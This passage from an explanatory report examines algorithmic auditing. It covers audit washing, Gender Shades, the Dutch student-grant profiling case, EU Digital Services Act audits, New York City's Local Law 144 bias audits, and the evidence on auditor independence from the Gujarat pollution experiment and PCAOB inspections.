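Suppose an Illinois auditor confirms that a developer kept every promise in a weak framework. The developer can show the audit report to customers, judges and legislators. Anyone who wants stricter rules then has to argue against an independent auditor as well as the company. Sceptics expect many AI audits to give companies some protection in this way, with little benefit to the public.

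### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this danger "audit washing" in 2022. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using audit procedures to legitimise unethical practices. One of its examples is software that claims to predict whether someone is a criminal. An auditor could truthfully report that such software is equally accurate for men and women. People would then argue about error rates and might forget to ask whether the police should buy the software at all.

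HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, set the scope when it hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024).

Power complained that empty audits reassure outsiders, and the sceptics add that reassured outsiders stop pressing for anything better. For example, a legislature that has required an audit may feel less need to ban a harmful system or let the people it harms sue.

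The argument is that audits seldom change what companies do and that they make stronger remedies less likely. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first claim. The second is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar legislatures with and without audit laws, and few places have had such laws for long.

### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them into four types. They also counted how many abstracts used the word "accountability".

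- Product, model and algorithm audits test a particular system, such as a search engine or a public agency's risk score (14% used the word).
- Data audits examine the datasets that developers use to train or test models (9%).
- Ecosystem audits study the people and institutions around a system, for example through workshops with families affected by a child welfare algorithm (33%).
- Meta-commentary proposes or criticises ways of auditing (28%).

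Counting a word is a crude measure, and the 33% is only five of 15 ecosystem abstracts. But Birhane and colleagues also found that academics rarely called for concrete change when they reported their findings. Many prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually studying their own employers' systems.

They then looked at audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and at reports that companies had commissioned on themselves. Journalists had the most effect. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements, and to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners also won changes, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, obtained an injunction in Idaho against cuts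 that an algorithm had made to disabled people's benefits. The effects of the consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's timing matters less than whether it names a specific target and makes specific demands. That fits their cases, but they compared hundreds of ordinary academic papers with two of the best-known investigative newsrooms. Journalists also publicise their successes, while a consultant who persuades a client to drop a bad tool leaves no public record. The ranking therefore probably exaggerates the gap between these groups.

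For the paper on audit tools, the same five researchers catalogued 390 tools, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. The most common kinds were tools for setting and managing standards (184) and for measuring a system's performance (116). There were 43 that helped auditors discover harms and 42 that helped them collect data. Only 13 supported advocacy, 12 gave controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped auditors communicate their findings. Some tools fall into more than one category.

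Two communication tools may be enough, since an auditor can publish a finding with a word processor and a telephone. The interviews by Ojewale and colleagues are better evidence of a problem. Auditors outside the companies struggled to get data, and one said that companies usually let in only "people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. Others feared retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had forced it to disable them, then backtracked when the Commission called this inaccurate. Ojewale and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts, so other auditors may have had an easier time.

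### What the sceptics want instead

Sceptics would change who audits companies and what happens after an audit, but few want to abolish audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

Critics want more audits by outsiders whom the company did not choose, and legal protection for those auditors when they collect data. They also want rights for the people affected. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends telling people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them, publishing the key parts of audit findings, and involving those most likely to be harmed. Critics also want a public body that can act on the results.

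For the résumé tool, this would mean telling a rejected applicant that software had ranked her and giving her a way to challenge the ranking. If many applicants complained, a researcher could test the tool without the vendor's permission, and a regulator could order the employer to stop using it. The applicant could use the audit, which now mostly provides evidence for the vendor, to support her case.

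Outside auditors also miss some problems, because they tend to study what they can reach. Of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed, 25 concerned search engines, and little of the work covered TikTok or LinkedIn. Auditors need inside access to examine risks within a company, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. For these audits, the sceptics' case is mostly about who chooses the auditor and who hears the result.

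### Facial analysis after Gender Shades

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They used the products as any customer could and compared error rates by sex and skin tone. Their audit, Gender Shades, named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them two months later, and the press covered them widely.

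Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the software did worst:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
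| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men had been below 1% from the start.

Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group in the table because nobody tested them in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The companies named in the audit may also have improved without it. IBM said it had been working on its software for nine months, according to Quartz, and Microsoft said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, according to Business Standard (2018).

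Still, the audit probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and each company could see its rivals' results in the same table. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained on them, though the published paper contained enough information to reconstruct the set.

The follow-up also shows why a company's own retest needs checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji found 17.0%. IBM counted only faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence.

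The improvement was also narrow, because the audit had put pressure on three companies over one task. A 2019 NIST study found that many programs for matching two photographs of a face still produced far more false matches for Asian and African American people than for white people. Doing better at the audited task also didn't settle whether the police should use such software.

### Dutch student grants

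The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. For about a decade it used a simple risk profile to decide whose homes to inspect for fraud. Students received higher risk scores if they were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. The profile did not include ethnicity.

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that lawyers for students accused of fraud said nearly all their clients had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile during an investigation. The accounting firm PwC examined the checks for the education ministry and reported in March 2024 that they had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The minister apologised. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, studied the profile separately, using figures from the national statistics office because DUO did not record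 students' backgrounds. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

This is about as much as anyone could ask of an audit, and it slightly weakens the sceptics' case, since the ministry and DUO had commissioned the auditors themselves. But journalists had already put pressure on the ministry to act, and the minister had to answer to parliament. A private company could have kept the same findings to itself.

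### Audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced the largest set of compulsory audits of companies that rely heavily on algorithms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, for example to children or elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must also hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report.

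Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* says that auditors checked them against 178 obligations. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

The auditors were willing to find against the companies they audited. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 overall verdicts (84%) were negative in the first round and 19 of 23 in the second. Auditors were particularly critical of how platforms handled the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported and how to contest the decision. In the second round, 43% of the reports were negative on this duty.

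But auditors found that most services met most of their obligations. The share of negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. KPMG, which did some of the audits, calls this steady improvement. It could also mean that companies had learned what auditors wanted to see, or that auditors had become more lenient. The results are also a poor guide to which services are dangerous. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second round, while the pornographic site Stripchat had none.

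Auditors were much gentler on the broad duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Albert found that in the first round they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. Several advised clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any existing feature should have had one. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, likewise criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how the platforms dealt with threats to elections.

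Only one service, X, received negative conclusions on those broad duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks. X declined to follow the advice, partly because the European Commission was already investigating it and might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

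BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors gave AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok no conclusion on the broad duties for this reason.

It is therefore hard to say whether the auditors and the Commission agree. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had opened 15 investigations. Five had reached preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. FTI concluded that X had also failed on the broad duties, but at that point the Commission had not decided whether it had. The European Commission (2026) announced in November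 its preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. But where auditors say nothing about the matters the Commission is investigating, nobody can check their judgement against its findings.

The third round of reports is now out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people read them. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

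### Publicity, access and punishment

Audits that led to change often had three things in common: people heard about the result, the auditor could get good evidence, and somebody had the power to punish.

| Case | Publicity | Evidence | Power to punish | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Heavy press coverage, rivals named together | Any customer could test the product | None directly | Error rates fell |
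| Dutch student grants | National news before the audits | Agency records and national statistics | Parliament and the courts | Profiling stopped, students repaid |
| HireVue | A public dispute over the audit | Scope set by the company | Federal Trade Commission, after a complaint | Facial analysis dropped |
| X, first audit | A long published report | Company records, some missing | European Commission, investigation unfinished | Advice rejected, auditor replaced |

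None of the three conditions was enough alone. X's report was public and the Commission could fine the company, yet X ignored the auditor. A regulator wasn't always necessary either, since no one could have fined IBM for its error rates. Publicity seems to work better when a finding is simple enough for a headline and customers can go elsewhere. But these are only four well-documented cases, and they differ in too many other ways to show which condition mattered most. New York's hiring law is a further test because it requires publication but little else.

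A regulator could run an experiment to separate the effects of publicity, access to records and enforcement. Suppose it recruits 400 employers that screen applicants with software, and researchers test each one by sending matched résumés. For each employer, the regulator then separately decides at random whether to publish the result under the employer's name, whether to give the auditor the employer's internal records as well, and whether an enforcement officer will open a case if the problem remains after six months. A year later, researchers who don't know which employers got which treatment repeat the test. Researchers also test another group of employers both times without telling them, which provides the comparison that Amazon and Kairos could not.

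Each choice splits the 400 employers into two halves. If 30% of employers fix the problem when the result stays private and 45% do when it is public, the difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points, so an effect of that size would stand out clearly from chance. Finding out whether publicity works only when an enforcement officer stands behind it is harder. That means comparing the effect of publicity in two groups of 200, which doubles the standard error, so the regulator would need about four times as many employers for the same precision.

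Employers might also hear about their rivals' results and react to those, as the facial analysis companies may have done. The regulator could reduce this problem by making a single decision about publicity for each city or industry, but the study would then need to be larger. It should also agree in advance to publish every result at the end, because otherwise some applicants would never learn that an employer had unfairly turned them away.

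## What New York City's bias audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to write one fixed AI test into law. Since July 2023, employers who use certain hiring software in the city have had to get a bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. Auditors are supposed to calculate the same ratios for the same groups, so that outsiders can compare the results.

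The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) in November 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a hearing on each before adopting the final version, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

### Whom the law covers and what it requires

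The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The job must usually be at a New York City office, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, explains that the law doesn't cover software used to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people haven't applied yet.

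The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé tool. One interviews only the 50 applicants the tool ranks highest, so the law applies. At the other, recruiters give the ranking and the applicant's experience equal weight, so the law doesn't apply. Someone who applied to both would have no way to tell which employer the law covered.

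A covered employer has three duties:

- It must have had an independent auditor examine the tool within the past year.
- It must publish a summary with the source of the data, the number of applicants and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

An employer that fails in these duties risks a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places no duties on the vendor. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, and an employer can keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, as long as the employer obeys the ordinary laws against discrimination.

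### Ratios for selections and for scores

If a tool picks applicants to advance, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as in the earlier examples. Many tools only give a score, so the auditor instead finds the median score of everyone in the data, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. They can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to check for bias by age or disability.

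The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers use it to choose candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 55%, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 of them men, the ratio for interviews is 5% divided by 15%, or 0.33, but the employer would publish 0.82. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

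### How pooled data can mislead

The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. This can hide a disparity or even reverse it:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.00 |

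Women are selected at a lower rate than men at each employer but at a higher rate in the pooled figures, where men now have the low ratio, 0.72. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because employer A selects 48% of its applicants and employer B only 19%, and most of the women applied to A. An auditor could avoid it by reporting each employer separately or by giving the two employers' rates equal weight. Equal weighting gives average rates of 40% for men and 30% for women, and the ratio is 0.75 again.

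An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or is using the tool for the first time. DCWP does not say how much of the data must be the employer's own. Employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so the table could combine results for engineers and warehouse staff.

An auditor can use test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from.

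### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

An employer with no report on its website may not have broken the law. It may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Some employers may have sent their notices by email, which is legal, or put the report on a page the students didn't find. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have done the audit but withheld the results for fear of a lawsuit.

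The compliance rate can't be calculated because outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If only 20 did, the 18 that published reports would mean 90% compliance. If 195 did, it would be 9%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. One violation that continues for a whole year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost much more, and publishing an audit with poor impact ratios would give plaintiffs evidence. The published audits therefore probably show better results than is typical, because the employers with the worst results have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

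Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and studied the public comments on the draft rules. As Gerchick and colleagues summarise it, they found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. Auditors described trouble getting the data they needed, partly because the duties fall on employers, while vendors usually hold the model and its training data. Auditors also worried that vague rules would let a dishonest company choose whichever figures looked best. Sixteen interviews can help explain how audits go wrong but are too few to show how often these problems occur.

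### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found reports from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public register, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

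In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, the researchers worked out the range each impact ratio could fall in. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and another x applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

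s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

To find the range for the ratio, assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to this group. Its selection rate is lowest if none of them advanced and highest if all of them did. Dividing those two rates by the top group's rate gives the ends of the range.

Suppose that, among applicants who stated their sex, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the published ratio for women is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were women who advanced, the rate would be 95 out of 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

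By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. This figure is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they were spread across the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, which the law doesn't require.

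Pooling data across employers also made the audits harder to interpret, because readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had so many identical numbers that they probably shared some analysis. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant rejected by JetBlue learns little from its report about how JetBlue used the tool.

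About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had an identical selection rate. Neither dataset can show how the tool treats real people.

Auditors even differed on the central calculation, the impact ratio, though the law seems to specify a single formula. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Most of these arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

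In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. This finding is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, a report would have a 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%, chance of containing at least one.

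Chance can produce a low ratio in a small group, so it would also be wrong to conclude that half the tools discriminate. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, the auditor must report on any group of 20 or more. If a tool selects 40% of every group in the long run, it will by chance select six or fewer of a given 20 people about a quarter of the time, which puts that group's ratio at 0.75 or lower. The law doesn't require a test for whether a low ratio could be due to chance, and without one, readers can't tell whether bias or chance produced it. Missing data can also hide a real disparity behind a good ratio.

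### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

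Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from work by Cornell University and the ACLU. All 32 had published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The 17 possible breaches are therefore not evidence about employers that published no audit, and the Comptroller did not establish that each one was a real violation. Even if half of them were not violations, DCWP would still have missed many.

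DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff complained through 311, the city's telephone line for public services, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. According to DLA Piper, DCWP also reviewed the companies without using its formal workbook for judging possible violations or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

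DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding offenders without them, or fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more consistent. They have an interest in that because their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the ACLU team's collection.

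### What changed in 2026

The test itself has stayed the same. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the agency plans to write or amend by June 2027, includes no changes to the rules on hiring tools. The median cut-off and the permission to pool data will probably last at least until then.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A study of employees could easily miss applicants who were not hired, the people most affected by screening software.

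Applicants can use DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page to complain about a missing audit, summary or notice. In August 2026, the page still listed July 5, 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

The agency has changed more than its rules. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is unclear how much of that effort will go into Local Law 144, because the agency is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that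 are hard to cancel.

### Three explanations

Critics of the law blame the test, the definition of who must take it, or the enforcement. All three explanations can be true because each accounts for a different failure.

The criticism of the test is the best supported, because much of it follows from the rules themselves. An employer can obey every rule and still publish a ratio based on a cut-off it doesn't use and mostly on other companies' applicants. Lam and colleagues, whose own criterion audit also requires evidence about governance and risk, had called the law too narrow for similar reasons. More inspectors would not fix this, and a better formula would not be enough on its own, because fairness measures can conflict and someone would still have to choose one. But the test's narrowness doesn't explain why so few employers published anything, since an easy test with no pass mark should,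 if anything, have made them more willing to publish.

The definition is a better explanation for the missing audits. The student investigators' results are consistent with most employers having decided that the law didn't apply to them, but they would also fit if few employers used such tools or if many ignored the law. There is no reliable count of how many employers use these tools. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report cited by Gerchick and colleagues, but the law doesn't cover software that only stores applications.

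The Comptroller's review is strong evidence of weak enforcement, at least for the audits that employers published, but weaker evidence about employers that published nothing, because nobody inspected them. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and seldom used it. DCWP defended itself by citing a lack of resources, which suggests that the Comptroller was right.

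The city could find out which problem matters most by inspecting a random sample of employers that have published no audit. Inspectors would ask what software each employer uses and watch recruiters review a real list of applicants.

| What inspectors find | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing scores or ranks applicants | No audit was due |
| A tool ranks applicants, but recruiters give other factors at least as much weight | The definition leaves out tools that still affect people |
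| The employer says its tool is exempt, but recruiters follow the ranking | Employers should not decide for themselves whether the law covers them |
| The employer knew the law applied and did nothing | Enforcement is too weak to worry employers |

With a sample of 200 employers, the city could estimate the share in each row to within about seven percentage points, which would be precise enough to show whether it should start with the definition or with enforcement.

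Inspectors would judge the test by visiting employers that published audits and recalculating the ratios from each employer's own records, using the cut-off its recruiters actually applied. If the new ratios were close to the published ones, the simple test would be working better than its critics think. If many fell from above 0.8 to well below it, in groups too large for chance to explain the drop, hiring more inspectors would mostly produce more misleading audits.

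None of this would show whether the law has made hiring fairer, because researchers would also need to know how applicants fared before July 2023, and the law did not require anyone to keep those records.

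## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

New York's law leaves employers and vendors to hire their own bias auditors, and most AI auditing works the same way. The auditee picks the auditor, agrees on a fee with it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The auditor therefore has a reason to please the auditee, and it can often do so without writing anything false.

Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool pays an auditor $40,000 a year. The vendor can ask the auditor to examine only graduate jobs and leave out the warehouse jobs that applicants have complained about. It can schedule the audit just after adjusting the tool, or just before releasing a new version. When the draft report arrives, the vendor can push for "we found no evidence of bias" instead of "we had too little data to look for bias". The auditor knows that an unfavorable report could cost it next year's fee,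 and perhaps a larger consulting contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state that has required audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator.

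The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

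The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before. The researchers randomly chose the other 233 for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
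4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors' readings put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' to show compliance.

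Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

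The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction in emissions shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They also tested the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but no comparison group had the other three changes without it.

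Gujarat made random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecking part of its regular scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the experiment.

### Auditing without a meter

The engineers could check an auditor because anyone with the right equipment can measure the pollution in waste water. A second auditor can check some AI findings in a similar way, by recalculating an impact ratio from the same records or rerunning a test on the same version of a model. But no instrument can measure whether a developer's risk assessment is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree about it.

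Rechecks deter bad work only if they expose it. Suppose an auditor gains *g* from a misleading report, a regulator rechecks a fraction *q* of reports, each recheck exposes a misleading report with probability *d*, and exposure costs the auditor *L*. Misleading readers doesn't pay if

q × d × L > g

Suppose a misleading report would win the auditor the vendor's next $40,000 fee, and the regulator rechecks 20% of reports, as in Gujarat. If the regulator catches 90% of the misleading reports among those it rechecks, the auditor must stand to lose more than about $222,000 if caught. If the finding is a matter of judgement and rechecks catch only 30%, the figure rises to about $667,000, which could bankrupt a small firm. Rechecking 60% of reports would bring it back to $222,000 but triple the regulator's work. Heavy penalties would also scare off honest auditors, who might lose their livelihood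 because a second auditor disagreed with them.

Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that may suit AI better: changing something at random to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant a known fault in a model and count which auditors find it. This would test the auditors' skill, but would test their honesty only if they thought the model belonged to a paying client.

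Randomly assigning auditors would be fairly easy for hiring tools, because there are many employers and much of the work is a repeatable calculation. It would be harder for frontier developers, because few firms can audit one and an auditor might need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complicated settings like this.

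### How well financial auditors do

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but under a 2002 law the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt that requirement.

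The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with the most serious kind of deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
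| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficiency here means the auditor did not have enough suitable evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. It does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. Similarly, an AI auditor who called a tool fair after reading ten records would have done a deficient audit even if the tool was fair. The percentages do not represent all audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky.

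The drop for the four biggest firms, from 20% overall in 2024 to 8% in 2025, may not be entirely real. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, calculates in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

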